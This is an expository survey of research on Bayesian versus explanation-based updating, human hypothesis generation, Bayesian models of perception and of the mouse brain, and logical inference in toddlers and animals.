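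Douven also replies that the bonus might have advantages that outweigh the risk of meeting such a bookmaker. He simulated drawing balls from an urn of ten, each violet or green. For each of the eleven possible mixtures, he did 1,000 runs of 500 draws, replacing the ball after each draw, and recorded when each rule first gave the true mixture a credence above 0.9. For every mixture, the draw at which this was most likely to happen came earlier with the bonus than with Bayes' rule. Douven and Schupbach (2015), in *Probabilistic alternatives to Bayesianism*, argue that using such a rule might let scientists publish sooner and stock traders make profitable trades sooner.

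Pettigrew objects that some terrible rules do even better by this measure. Someone following one such rule keeps the same opinion through the first nine draws, becomes certain after the tenth that the urn's mixture exactly matches the ten balls drawn, and never changes their mind. If they ever reach the truth, they do so at the tenth draw, so the rule counts as very fast. The measure doesn't count how often people following a rule become confident of something false.

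Pettigrew also cites Peter Brown's 1976 proof that, judged by a person's own prior, Bayes' rule can be expected to lead to decisions at least as good as those from any other way of updating. Suppose somebody offers a $70 bet after the draw from the three-ball urn, which returns $100 if most of the balls have the colour just drawn. A Bayesian, whose credence is 0.667, refuses the bet, while a person who adds the bonus accepts it and will lose $3.33 on average.

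Other simulations have favoured the bonus on broader measures. In *Inference to the best explanation in uncertain evidential situations*, simulated agents estimated a coin's bias when they were only partly sure how each toss had landed. Agents using a version of the bonus rule usually reached more accurate credences than agents using the standard extension of Bayes' rule to uncertain evidence, and reached them faster. Douven and Wenmackers (2017), in *Inference to the Best Explanation versus Bayes's Rule in a Social Setting*, found that the bonus also did better when agents took account of one another's beliefs.

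These results do not contradict Brown's proof, which assumes that the evidence is certain and that the person's prior is the right guide to how often each possibility occurs. A bonus can help when these assumptions fail, or when speed matters more than average accuracy. The simulations support Douven and Schupbach's claim, which is only that each rule suits some situations. Brown's proof is still a good reason to use Bayes' rule when someone trusts their prior and can do the calculation.

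### Whether explanations affect people's credences

People might add something like a bonus whether or not they should. In an experiment by Jonah Schupbach, 26 people saw two urns. Urn A held 30 black balls and 10 white ones, and urn B held 15 black and 25 white. The experimenter tossed a coin to choose an urn, without revealing which, and drew ten balls from it without putting any back. After each draw, participants rated how well each urn explained the balls drawn so far, then judged how likely those balls were to have come from urn A.

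In *The role of explanatory considerations in updating*, Douven and Schupbach (2015) used these data to predict people's credences. A model using only the correct Bayesian posterior had an R² of 0.83. Adding the two explanation ratings raised the R² to 0.90 and reduced the unexplained variation by about two fifths. This improvement was far larger than one would expect from simply adding two predictors.

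However, each person gave the ratings and the credences moments apart. Someone who already thought urn A was likely may have rated it a good explanation for that reason, so the ratings could predict the credences without influencing them.

Douven and Schupbach also tried replacing the ratings with formulas for explanatory power. One of these comes from Popper:

(P(E given H) − P(E)) / (P(E given H) + P(E))

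Here E is the evidence and H the hypothesis. After a single black ball, urn A scores 0.14 and urn B scores −0.20. Models with such formulas also predicted credences better than the Bayesian posterior alone, though less well than the model with people's own ratings. Using formulas instead of ratings avoids the problem of people rating an urn highly because they already believe in it. But the formulas use the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, so they may improve the fit just by letting the model follow a curved relation between the correct posterior and people's answers. People's general tendency to misjudge the strength of evidence could produce such a curve even if explanations had no effect on their credences.

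The bonus rule also conflicts with what people usually do in such tasks. The rule raises credence in the best explanation above the Bayesian answer, but in Ward Edwards's very similar experiment with poker chips, people's credences fell well below that answer. Douven and Schupbach did not test a particular bonus rule on these data, and their results are better evidence that people depart from Bayes' rule than that they do so by adding a bonus.

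### The preference for a single cause

Experiments that vary the explanations directly avoid some of these problems. In *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, Lombrozo (2007) asked students to diagnose an alien, Treda, who has sore "minttels" and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome causes both symptoms, Morad's disease causes only the soreness, and a Humel infection causes only the spots. When students did not know how common these conditions were, 96 per cent chose the syndrome as the most satisfying explanation. This could be sensible, since having one rare disease is usually more likely than having two.

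Lombrozo then told 144 other students how many of the planet's 750 aliens had each disease. In the most extreme version, 50 had the syndrome, while 610 and 620 had the two common diseases. If the two common diseases are independent, about 504 aliens have both, ten times as many as have the syndrome. Yet 39 per cent of students chose the syndrome. Lack of mathematical skill does not seem to be the main reason, because 69 per cent of all the students solved a separate problem that required the same kind of calculation.

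Lombrozo found that the students chose roughly as if they had multiplied the odds in favour of the syndrome by four and then picked each explanation in proportion to its resulting probability. The table shows the percentages this implies for five of the eight versions.

| Odds of the syndrome against both diseases | Probability of the syndrome (%) | Probability after multiplying the odds by four (%) | Students who chose the syndrome (%) |
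|---|---|---|---|
| 15 to 1 | 94 | 98 | 94 |
| 9 to 10 | 47 | 78 | 89 |
| 2 to 3 | 40 | 73 | 61 |
| 1 to 2 | 33 | 67 | 67 |
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 29 | 39 |

Only 18 students saw each version, so the individual percentages are imprecise. Lombrozo interprets the factor of four as a prior that favours simple explanations. But the numbers of sick aliens already provide a prior, and a Bayesian who accepted them would have no reason to add a second prior favouring simplicity.

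Choosing the simple explanation also seems to have affected what people remembered. In another experiment, 108 students saw pictures of healthy and sick aliens instead of reading totals. About 7 per cent of the aliens had the syndrome, which was the simple explanation. When the odds against the syndrome were 2 to 1, students who chose it estimated on average that 19 per cent had it, while those who chose the two diseases estimated 8 per cent. Students who chose the syndrome when the odds were more favourable did not overestimate it in this way, so Lombrozo concludes that the choice probably distorted the estimates rather than the other way round.

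The preference for the syndrome mostly disappeared when Lombrozo also told people how many aliens had both of the other diseases, so that they did not have to work it out. With odds of 2 to 3, the share who chose the syndrome fell from 61 per cent to 17 per cent. Asking for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one made less difference, since 46 per cent still chose the syndrome. People therefore seem to rely on simplicity largely when they are unsure of the probabilities.

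The preference for simple explanations also depends on how causes and effects are connected. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* reports that, in a study of 544 adults, the preference was strongest when the two effects were independent, as Treda's symptoms are. It was weaker when two causes had to act together to produce one effect, and it reversed under another arrangement.

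### Explanation as a way to estimate probabilities

The philosopher Peter Lipton and others have argued that inference to the best explanation and Bayesian updating are compatible. People rarely know the priors and likelihoods that Bayes' rule requires, so on this view they estimate them partly by considering how simple an explanation is, how well it fits what they already believe, and how well it would account for the evidence.

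Pettigrew describes how he and a friend saw a shadow leave a bathroom that they thought was empty. The friend concluded that it was a ghost, and Pettigrew concluded that they had failed to notice the friend's mother going in. They may have had different priors for ghosts. They could also have agreed that ghosts were improbable but disagreed about the likelihood, if the friend thought that a ghost would probably show itself in this way. In either case, both could follow Bayes' rule and choose what they considered the best explanation.

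Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested this view by giving 233 people stories like the one about Treda and asking for their priors, their likelihoods and their verdicts on each explanation. People gave the simple explanation a higher average prior than the complex one (33 per cent compared with 23) and a higher likelihood (81 per cent compared with 66). Both results fit the compatibilist view.

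But after Vrantsidis and Lombrozo adjusted for these differences, people's posteriors still favored the simple explanation by about 28 percentage points. In a second study, they gave another 233 people the priors and likelihoods that the first group had estimated, and the advantage fell to 13 points. Simplicity mattered less when people had less to work out, which suggests that they also use it as a shortcut to the posterior. The remaining 13 points are harder for a strict compatibilist to explain, because people who were given the priors and likelihoods did not need simplicity to estimate them.

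This advantage may arise partly because people ignore the causes an explanation says are absent. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo, in *Inside Ockham's Razor*, tested this with a clock that runs slow and skips hours. Misplaced spring-plugs would cause both problems, while worn gears would cause one and a winding malfunction the other. Participants compared "misplaced spring-plugs, but no worn gears or winding malfunction" with "worn gears and a winding malfunction, but no misplaced spring-plugs".

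Suppose each of three faults occurs independently in 80 per cent of clocks. The simple explanation requires one fault to be present and the other two absent, so its prior probability is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent. The complex explanation requires two to be present and one absent, so its prior probability is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 per cent. Both explanations guarantee the clock's problems, so observing those problems leaves the complex one four times as probable. Someone who ignores the absent faults will compare 80 per cent with 64 per cent and prefer the simple explanation.

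On average, people judged the simple explanation more probable even when the faults were this common. The preference weakened in further experiments that drew attention to the absent causes, for instance by making the effects depend on their absence. These results resemble the claim in mental-model theory that people represent what is true in a possibility and leave out what is false. They also mean that some of the apparent preference for simplicity arises because people mistake which possibilities they are comparing. That part can be explained without a bonus for good explanations or a sensible prior.

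### Hypotheses that nobody has thought of

Bayes' rule cannot supply a missing hypothesis, such as the burst pipe in the lawn example. A person can reserve some credence for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. But to apply Bayes' rule, they would then need the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, and nobody can work out what an unknown cause would do.

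Suppose a person moves 0.05 of the prior from "no rain" to the catch-all. Rain keeps its prior of 0.2, which leaves 0.75 for dry nights with familiar causes. The likelihood of wet grass is still 0.9 with rain and 0.1 on those dry nights. If the unknown cause would never wet the grass, the posterior for rain is 0.18/0.255, or 0.71. If it always would, the posterior is 0.18/0.305, or 0.59. Nobody can tell from the evidence which figure is right until someone specifies what the unknown cause might be.

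*BRAPO* (2026) uses a reserve of this kind in an AI system that searches for better computer programs. Each hypothesis in the system predicts the results of experiments before they are run. The reserve spreads some probability over a wider range of results than any hypothesis predicts, so the system does not treat a result as impossible when every hypothesis rules it out. Such a result can show that a hypothesis is missing, but the system still has to come up with one.

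Thinking of a new hypothesis is also not evidence in the usual Bayesian sense. A person who hears the suggestion that a pipe may have burst has learned nothing new about the lawn, but now has to decide how much of the catch-all's credence to give to a burst pipe. Bayes' rule does not determine that amount, because the person had no earlier credence in a burst pipe to update.

### How people generate hypotheses

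Dasgupta, Schulz and Gershman (2017), in *Where do hypotheses come from?*, try to explain why people reason almost as Bayes' rule requires in some tasks and make systematic errors in others. They argue that people do well when they are given the possible hypotheses and go wrong when they have to come up with their own. This may explain errors in more open-ended problems, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since most people fail the taxi and breast cancer problems even though they are given all the hypotheses.

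In their model, people generate hypotheses by sampling, and more probable ones come to mind more often. With unlimited time, the sample would match the Bayesian posterior, but people stop after a few hypotheses and effectively give no credence to any they haven't thought of. The samples in this model are hypotheses, whereas the Bayesian sampler described earlier draws examples to estimate the probability of a stated event.

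The model predicts that the wording of a question can change people's answers by changing which hypotheses they consider first. Suppose a car won't start and someone is asked how likely it is that the fault is electrical. Asking about "a flat battery, a blown fuse or any other electrical fault" should make no difference, because the two questions cover the same possibilities. But naming these typical faults starts the person off with probable hypotheses, which raises the estimate. If the question instead names unusual faults, such as "a cable chewed by mice", the person uses part of a small sample on improbable hypotheses and gives a lower estimate.

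Earlier researchers had found both effects, but in separate experiments. Dasgupta and colleagues produced both in the same kind of task by changing only whether the question listed typical or atypical examples. This is good evidence for the model, because a general tendency to overestimate or underestimate listed possibilities would explain only one of the effects. The model also predicts how the effects should change when people are hurried or doing a second task at the same time, since they should then generate fewer hypotheses. The experiments only partly confirmed these predictions. According to Dasgupta and colleagues, the same sampling process can reproduce several other known biases, including people's tendency to stay too close to an initial guess.

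A more recent model separates generating hypotheses from evaluating them. In *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), a language model generates a small pool of hypotheses, each written both in English and as a computer program. The system uses probabilities to compare them, then chooses the question or experiment that should best distinguish between them. The paper treats the language model as a stand-in for quick human association, which brings ideas to mind without checking them. Ellis's earlier model of the number game also separated these two steps but did not choose its own experiments.

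*Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) compared people with language models on finding the rule that turns one list of numbers into another. Language-model systems that proposed rules in words and then turned them into programs did about as well as people. The quality of the proposed rules limited the systems' success, so coming up with good candidates seems to be a major difficulty for them. People may fail for different reasons, because a system can match their scores while making different mistakes.

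All these models draw on ideas the person or system can already express. They can explain why someone who knows about burst pipes fails to think of one on seeing a wet lawn, but they are much less useful for explaining how chemists came to think of oxygen when their theories included no such substance, a case closer to what Peirce meant by abduction.

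## Perception, movement and brain recordings

Bayesian models have had their greatest successes with things people do without noticing how, such as judging an object's size or aiming a hand. For example, people see a shaded disc as a bump or a hollow by assuming that light comes from above, though few know they assume this. Rescorla argues that people have credences they use but cannot state, and that wrong answers to written probability problems are weak evidence against models of these unnoticed processes, much as failing a class in symbolic logic doesn't show that a student never makes deductions.

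Perception also gives experimenters more control. They can estimate the likelihoods by repeating a judgement hundreds of times and measuring how much one person's answers vary. They can set the prior by deciding how often each stimulus appears. The main complaint about the models of generalisation is that researchers can choose priors and likelihoods to fit the answers, and these experiments leave much less room for that.

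### Combining sight and touch

Suppose that someone looks at a block while holding it. Judgements of its width by sight alone have a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, and judgements by touch alone have a standard deviation of 2. If both are right on average, their errors are independent and bell-shaped, and the person has no prior expectation about the width, Bayes' rule gives a weighted average. Each weight is proportional to 1 divided by the variance (the square of the standard deviation):

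- sight: (1/1) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.8
- touch: (1/4) / (1/1 + 1/4) = 0.2

If the block looks 50 millimetres wide and feels 55, the best estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51. The variance of such estimates is 0.8² × 1 + 0.2² × 4 = 0.8, so their standard deviation is about 0.89. The combination is more precise than sight alone, even though touch is less precise than sight. A simple average would have a standard deviation of 1.12, which is less precise than using sight alone.

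The scatter matters because a person could give the same average answer without combining the senses. Someone who relied on sight in 80 per cent of trials and on touch in the rest would also say 51 on average when the senses disagree. But when the senses agree, that person's answers would have a standard deviation of about 1.26. Only someone who combines the two senses within a single judgement can reduce it to 0.89.

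*Humans integrate visual and haptic information in a statistically optimal fashion* (Ernst and Banks, 2002) tested people against this standard. "Haptic" means by touch. Participants judged the height of a virtual ridge that they could see, feel between finger and thumb, or both. Ernst and Banks first measured each person's precision with each sense alone, then used the results to predict how much weight the person would give each sense, and how precise they would be, when using both. The predictions were close. When Ernst and Banks made the image noisier, people relied more on touch, as the standard requires.

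Mangalam (2025), in *The myth of the Bayesian brain*, objects that researchers in studies like this one typically infer the priors and likelihoods from the behaviour they want to explain. That is unfair to this experiment, which inferred the likelihoods from behaviour on trials with a single sense and used them to predict behaviour on other trials. A better criticism is that the experiment hardly involved a prior. It shows that people weight evidence by its reliability, which is only part of Bayesian updating.

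People should also combine two signals only if both come from the same object. Signals from different places probably come from different objects. Gepshtein, Burge and colleagues (2005) found that precision was close to the optimum when the seen and felt objects were in the same place, and lower when they were apart.

### Priors for movement

In 2004 Konrad Körding and Daniel Wolpert tested whether people learn a prior and use it correctly. Participants reached for a target in virtual reality without seeing their hand. Halfway through the movement, a cursor briefly showed the finger's position, shifted sideways. The shift varied from trial to trial around an average of 1 centimetre, and the cursor could be sharp or blurred. On some trials no cursor appeared. Practised participants then aimed about 1 centimetre away from the target in the direction opposite to the shift, so they had learned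 its average.

The best estimate of the shift is a weighted average of the shift the person sees and the average shift. Suppose that the shifts average 1 centimetre, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the cursor seems to be off by 2 centimetres. If the cursor is so blurred that the error in what the person sees also has a standard deviation of 0.5, the two weights are equal and the estimate is 1.5 centimetres. If the cursor is sharp and that error has a standard deviation of 0.1, the estimate is 1.96 centimetres.

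People relied more on the average shift when the cursor was more blurred, as Bayes' rule requires. Körding and Wolpert compared the Bayesian strategy with two simpler ones, neither of which would produce this pattern. If people always corrected for the shift they saw, they would correct by 2 centimetres on average, however blurred the cursor was. If they learned by trial and error how much to correct for each position of the cursor, they would have to use the same corrections for sharp and blurred cursors, because they saw where their finger had ended up only on trials with a sharp one. Rescorla adds that some participants learned a prior with two peaks. Hewitson, Sowman and Kaplan (2018) replicated the main behavioural results.

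Learning the average shift doesn't require Bayes' rule. Cheng and Sabes (2007), in *Calibration of visually guided reaching is driven by error-corrective learning*, shifted what people saw as they reached. People corrected for at least 20 per cent of the error after each movement, although they were unaware of the shift. A simple rule that adjusts the aim after every error, with some drift back to normal, was enough to describe this. Such a rule could explain how Körding and Wolpert's participants learned the average, but not why they relied on it more when the cursor was blurred.

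Experiments on navigation provide similar evidence. People who steer to a remembered place in virtual reality often go too far. The older explanation is that they add up their speed imperfectly, so some of the distance "leaks" away. Rescorla favours a Bayesian explanation, that they have a prior for slow movement and so underestimate how far they have come. When experimenters thinned out the texture on the ground, which makes speed harder to see, people overshot more. The Bayesian explanation predicts this because a prior should have more influence when the evidence is worse, whereas the leak should stay the same.

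### Where perception falls short

In 2018 Dobromir Rahnev and Rachel Denison reviewed many experiments in which perceptual decisions were not optimal, and sorted the failures into eight classes. People adjust too little when one answer becomes more common than the other, balance speed and accuracy poorly, give two cues the wrong weights, and report too much or too little confidence. Rahnev and Denison recommended that researchers stop asking whether perception is optimal and build detailed models of what observers do.

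This is strong evidence against the claim that perception always matches Bayes' rule. A catalogue of failures cannot show how common failures are, however.

Some apparent failures may also have a Bayesian explanation. If two objects weigh the same, the smaller one feels heavier. A prior that large things are heavy seems to predict the opposite. Rescorla cites a model that reproduces the illusion by assuming that people also estimate how dense the objects are. The model is reasonable, but it explains an illusion that was already known, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction such as the one about texture on the ground.

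### A prior in the brains of mice

If animals use priors, researchers might be able to find those priors in the brain. The International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration between research groups in Europe and the United States, trained 139 mice in 12 laboratories on the same task. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) describes recordings from 621,733 single neurons or small clusters of neurons that the equipment could not separate.

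In each trial, a striped pattern appeared on the left or right of a screen, and the mouse turned a wheel to bring it to the centre. The mouse received water for a correct choice, and a burst of noise and a two-second wait for a mistake. After 90 trials in which both sides were equally likely, the pattern appeared on the right with a probability of 0.2 or 0.8. This probability stayed the same for a block of 20 to 100 trials, then switched without warning. In about a ninth of trials the pattern was invisible, and the mouse could only guess which side would earn the water.

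Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, report that mice chose correctly in 58.7 per cent of trials where the pattern was invisible. They also simulated an ideal Bayesian observer that knew how the task worked, inferred the current block from where the patterns had appeared, and chose each side in proportion to its probability of being correct. This observer scored 61.1 per cent, so the mice achieved almost four fifths of its advantage over guessing. An observer that always chose the more probable side would have done better than both.

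When the mice could see a pattern, they also combined it with their expectations roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Suppose a mouse's credence in "right" is 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. A faint pattern that favours "left" by 2 to 1 leaves odds of 2 to 1 in favour of "right". A clear pattern that favours "left" by 1,000 to 1 makes the prior almost irrelevant. The mice's choices depended on the block most when the pattern was invisible, and hardly at all when it was clearest. A habit of turning the wheel one way would have had the same effect at every contrast.

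Findling and colleagues tried to predict the ideal Bayesian's prior from neural activity in the half-second before each pattern appeared. Slow drifts in the recordings could easily look like a slowly changing prior, so they compared each result with those from 1,000 simulated sequences that the mouse had never seen. Of 242 brain regions, 73 (30 per cent) passed this test, while about 12 would pass by chance. A stricter analysis, which added images of activity near the brain's surface and corrected for the number of regions, left 58 (24 per cent).

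These regions included areas that plan movement, the primary visual cortex, and the relay that connects it to the eyes. If the prior affected only the final decision, it should not appear so early in visual processing. Findling and colleagues consider the result consistent with a network in which expectations pass between regions in both directions. The decoded prior also predicted which way the mice would turn when the pattern was invisible.

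The signal might only reflect the mice leaning or looking towards the side they expected. In 65 of 171 sessions, video of the mice's bodies predicted the prior to some extent. But neural activity still predicted the part of the prior that the video could not, and activity in the two visual areas predicted the part that eye movements could not. Preparation for turning the wheel is harder to rule out, since Meshulam and colleagues found signals of upcoming movement almost everywhere in the brain. Findling and colleagues reply that the signal's name matters less than its properties. It predicts choices and reflects the last five or six trials. These properties show that the mice have an expectation of some kind, but being ready to turn right is not necessarily the same as having a credence that the pattern will be on the right.

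For most mice in most sessions, a running average of the mouse's own recent choices, with older choices counting for less, fit its behaviour better than the ideal Bayesian model and the other models tested. At the typical rate of forgetting, each new choice moves the expectation about 18 per cent of the way towards the side chosen. The table compares this with an ideal Bayesian that starts with equal credence in the two kinds of block and ignores the small chance that the block has just switched.

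| Expectation that the next pattern will be on the right | Ideal Bayesian | Running average |
|---|---|---|
| At first | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| After one pattern on the right and a correct choice | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| After two | 0.76 | 0.67 |

This slower learning fits the mice's recovery after a block switch, which had a time constant of about 5 trials, compared with 2.4 for the ideal Bayesian.

The two accounts also make different predictions about what happens after errors. A mouse that turns right and gets no water could infer that the pattern was on the left, so an ideal Bayesian learns as much from errors as from successes. A running average of choices shifts toward the wrong side after an error. The mice did worse on invisible trials after errors than after correct choices, as the running average predicts. Simulated choices based on the prior decoded from their brains showed the same difference.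 Neural activity also predicted the running average better than it predicted the ideal prior.

With the best rate of forgetting, which is close to the one the mice used, the running average performs only 1.9 per cent below the ideal. So the mice came close to matching Bayes' rule, but the study is good evidence against the claim that they worked out the prior by applying the rule.

### What a good fit shows

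Researchers disagree about what to conclude when a Bayesian model fits. Rescorla, a realist, thinks the successful models are at least roughly true, so priors and posteriors are real mental states that cause what people see and do. On the "as if" reading, a model only summarises how responses depend on sensory input.

Mangalam complains that supporters of the "Bayesian brain" switch between these readings, claiming a mechanism when the data fit and retreating to "as if" when the data don't. *The illusion of internal models in biological movement*, a related 2025 paper, warns that neural activity can vary with the quantities in a model even if the brain doesn't implement the model. In the mouse study, for example, researchers could decode the ideal Bayesian prior from dozens of brain regions, although the animals were probably tracking something simpler that usually resembles it.

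Mangalam also lists results that would refute the Bayesian brain hypothesis. One is a failure to find any effect of expectations on neural activity, and the mouse study supports the hypothesis on this point. Another is a persistent departure from optimal behaviour that noise, heuristics and approximation cannot explain. Since a running average is a heuristic, the mice's errors would not count against the hypothesis, which makes this test very hard to fail. Hahn (2014), in *The Bayesian boom*, answered earlier critics by examining specific models and argued that the criticisms do not apply to all of them. That seems right for Ernst and Banks's experiment, which made a prediction that could easily have failed.

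The philosopher Michael Kirchhoff rejects the realist reading more generally. In *Author’s Reply to Corey Maley*, he accepts computational models as tools for studying the brain but denies that they show the brain literally computing. Friston, in *The Physics of ‘As If’*, defends a Bayesian account based on the free energy principle, which derives something like Bayesian inference from the physics of systems that keep themselves separate from their surroundings. Kirchhoff replies in *Response to Karl Friston* that explaining the brain by probabilistic inference requires idealising it. The generality of Friston's principle is also a problem for realists. Mangalam notes that some have suggested the same mathematics applies to candle flames. If it does, it cannot show that brains contain credences in any sense in which flames do not.

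The philosopher Ned Block makes a similar point with pea plants. In one experiment, each plant had roots in two pots with the same average nutrient level, but the level stayed constant in one pot and varied in the other. The plants grew more roots in the constant pot when the average was high, and more in the variable pot when it was low. A sensible gambler would do the same, but plants have no nervous system and presumably no credences. Block argues that evolution could have given us perceptual systems that likewise only behave as if they used probabilities. Rescorla replies that no Bayesian model of root growth explains several different findings and makes precise predictions, as the model of walking does.

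Rescorla also argues that realism explains why responses change when the environment does. In one experiment, people walked a distance in virtual reality and then tried to reproduce it. Their attempts were biased towards the average distance in that session, whether the distances were mostly short or mostly long. A realist can say that their priors had shifted to match the distances they had walked. Block answers that a system that imitates the effects of a prior might also imitate the effects of changing it. Rescorla wants to see a specific model that does this.

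There are now some candidates. *Population codes of prior knowledge learned through environmental regularities* describes an artificial neural network that learned from its errors to use priors optimally, by changing how easily its units became active and without tracking explicit probabilities. Rescorla replies to models of this type that the walkers got almost no feedback, so they had few errors to learn from. But a running average like the mice's needs no feedback, and could explain why people's estimates moved towards the session's average. A realist could accept this and say that the running average is how the prior changes. The disagreement would then be about whether people combine that average with new evidence by Bayes' rule.

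Xue and Rahnev (2026), in *The explicit-Bayes hypothesis for cognition*, propose testing whether the mind's algorithm applies Bayes' rule. In one of their examples, people judge which way a faint pattern is tilted under every combination of four priors, four reward schemes and four contrast levels. These 64 conditions should be enough to distinguish models that calculate a posterior from models that compare the strength of the evidence with a threshold. With fewer conditions, the two kinds of model may give identical answers. On a logarithmic scale, Bayes' rule adds the prior odds to the strength of the evidence, so moving the threshold by the right amount has the same effect.

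So far, researchers have mostly run such tests on people's confidence in what they saw. Xue and Rahnev report that models without Bayes' rule have done better, but they call the findings preliminary, and some of the findings come from their own laboratory. People may work out their confidence separately from the perception, so these results don't settle how people combine sight and touch.

Levy also asks whether successful Bayesian models could show that people are rational. According to a leading model, people judge whether a tower of bricks will fall by mentally simulating it a few times, perhaps three to seven. With five simulations, an estimate of a true probability of 0.7 would typically be wrong by about 0.2. People also make conjunction errors about towers, for instance by judging "the tower will fall and the red bricks will land in front of the blue ones" more probable than "the tower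 will fall". Supporters of the model say this happens because people simulate only part of the scene, but Levy argues that the judgement is still a fallacy even if that explanation is right.

A physicist who approximates an answer either deliberately chooses a method that takes less work or uses one that can get as close to the truth as needed. Levy argues that the mind in these models usually does neither. Some researchers reply that people are rational in making good use of limited time and memory. Levy says this changes the question from whether people's beliefs fit the evidence to whether their methods serve their goals.

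This argument is convincing about the norm, but it doesn't refute Rescorla, because people could really have priors and posteriors and still update them too crudely to count as rational. The argument also applies less to Ernst and Banks's participants, whose judgements were close to the exact Bayesian answer.

### From perception to deliberate reasoning

Levy's main target is reasoning by a person rather than perception, and the success of Bayesian models of perception may not carry over to such reasoning. Rescorla accepts that perception could follow Bayesian norms closely while high-level decisions do not, and says that few Bayesian models in other areas have explained as much as those of perception and movement.

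We have good reasons to expect perception and deliberate reasoning to differ. Combining sight and touch takes one weighted average, and people practise it whenever they pick something up. A doctor making a diagnosis may have to consider many combinations of diseases, including some that have not come to mind, and may never find out whether the diagnosis was right. Mice can also combine expectations with evidence, so the ability does not depend on anything like deliberate human reasoning.

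If Rescorla is right that failing the taxi problem does not show that people's perception is un-Bayesian, then success at reaching for a target does not show that they reason in a Bayesian way about taxis either. A more direct test would give the same people the same priors and likelihoods both in a reaching task and in a written problem. If they used the prior well when reaching but ignored it on paper, they evidently could not draw on their perceptual skill when reasoning deliberately.

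## Logical inference in infants and animals

In a story told by the Stoic logician Chrysippus, a dog chasing a rabbit reaches a point where the path splits into three. It sniffs the first two paths, finds no scent on either, and runs down the third without sniffing. The dog seems to have reasoned "A, B or C; not A; not B; therefore C". This is a longer version of the disjunctive syllogism, the deduction "A or B; not A; therefore B". Chrysippus eventually decided that the dog was doing something simpler, as Engelmann, Haux and colleagues recount in *Do chimpanzees reason logically?* (2023). Dogs and infants do not use the words "or" and "not", so if they can make this deduction, it does not depend on language.

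*The emergence of reasoning by the disjunctive syllogism in early childhood* (Mody and Carey, 2016) describes a 2001 experiment in which an experimenter walked behind three screens and left a reward behind one of them. Someone who finds nothing behind two screens and deduces that the reward is behind the third should hurry there. Children aged 4 to 6 sped up, but dogs slowed down, as animals tend to do when a search keeps failing.

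### Three ways to find the food

Most experiments use a simpler task, in a form the psychologist Josep Call published in 2004. An experimenter hides food in one of two cups, shows that one cup is empty, and lets the animal choose. At least some great apes, baboons, capuchin monkeys, dogs, ravens and grey parrots choose the other cup. Mody and Carey found that 24 toddlers aged 23 months chose the other cup in 78.5 per cent of trials.

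An animal could succeed in at least three ways. It could deduce that the food must be in the other cup, either by applying a rule or by imagining the food in each cup and discarding one possibility. It could avoid the empty cup without having any belief about the other one. Or it could use a strategy Mody and Carey call "maybe A, maybe B", in which it treats each cup separately as a place where food might be, rules out A, and tries B because B might still contain food. With this strategy, seeing that A is empty does not make the animal more confident about B.

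Some apes and parrots can choose the cup with food even when they haven't seen that the other is empty. In one version of the cup task, they watch an experimenter put a different food in each cup. The experimenter then removes one food out of their sight and shows it to them, and they choose the cup that still contains the other food. But the "maybe A, maybe B" account can explain this too.

Mody and Carey tested for deduction with four cups arranged in two pairs. They hid one sticker in each pair, then showed the child that one cup was empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has only an even chance of containing one. A child who deduces this should choose the cup that is certain to have a sticker, whereas a child using either of the simpler strategies should choose it a third of the time.

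In a three-cup version, the experimenter hides one sticker in a single cup and another in one of a pair of cups. The single cup is the best choice, and the child can work this out without elimination. This version tests whether the child prefers a certain reward to a possible one, a preference the four-cup task relies on but doesn't test.

The table shows how often children chose the best cup. Each age group had 24 children, and a child who guessed would choose the best cup 33 per cent of the time.

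| Age | Three cups (%) | Four cups (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2½ | 47 | 36 |
| 3 | 60 | 58 |
| 4 | 71 | 64 |
| 5 | 72 | 76 |

In the four-cup task, the youngest children almost never chose the empty cup, but they chose at random among the other three. They may have been unable to make the deduction, or may have lost track of the two pairs of cups.

The older children need not have used logic in a strict sense. Rescorla suggested in 2009 that an animal could solve such problems by raising the probability of one option as that of another falls. Mody and Carey reply that children aged 3 to 5 were probably certain where the sticker was in the four-cup task, because they did as well as in the three-cup task, where they had watched it go into the single cup. But exact Bayesian updating would also make them certain, since credence in the partner cup rises from 0.5 to 1 when its neighbour turns out to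 be empty. Both methods therefore lead to the same choice.

A later version controls for the possibility that children just choose the cup next to the one the experimenter handled. The experimenter removes a sticker from one cup, so its partner must be empty and the child should go to the other pair. Engelmann and colleagues cite a 2021 study that used both versions. When the experimenter revealed an empty cup, even 2½-year-olds chose its partner in 72 per cent of trials. When the experimenter removed a sticker, 2-year-olds went to the other pair in only 54 per cent of trials and 3-year-olds in 60 per cent, both below the 67 per cent expected from guessing. Five-year-olds went to the other pair in 98 per cent.

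*Do older 2-year-olds deploy explicit possibility concepts in action planning?* (2026) reports that older 2-year-olds still fail the three-cup task. If they cannot distinguish a certain reward from a possible one, logic is unlikely to explain their success with four cups. There is better evidence that 3-year-olds can make the deduction. They did better than chance in both of Mody and Carey's tasks, and *Three-Year-Old Children Can Reason via Disjunctive Syllogism* reaches the same conclusion from two further experiments.

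### Infants' looking times and toddlers' glances

Younger children might understand more than their choices reveal. In *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018), Cesana-Arlotti, Martín and colleagues showed infants films of two objects with identical tops, such as an umbrella and a doll. Both objects went behind a screen, and a cup scooped up one of them so that only its top was visible. The screen then dropped to reveal the umbrella, so the doll had to be in the cup. In half of the trials, the cup contained an umbrella instead.

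Infants usually look longer at things they do not expect. Nineteen-month-olds looked at the unexpected umbrella for an average of 10.5 seconds and at the doll for 7.7 seconds. For 12-month-olds, the averages were 7.6 and 6.2 seconds. Each experiment tested 24 infants.

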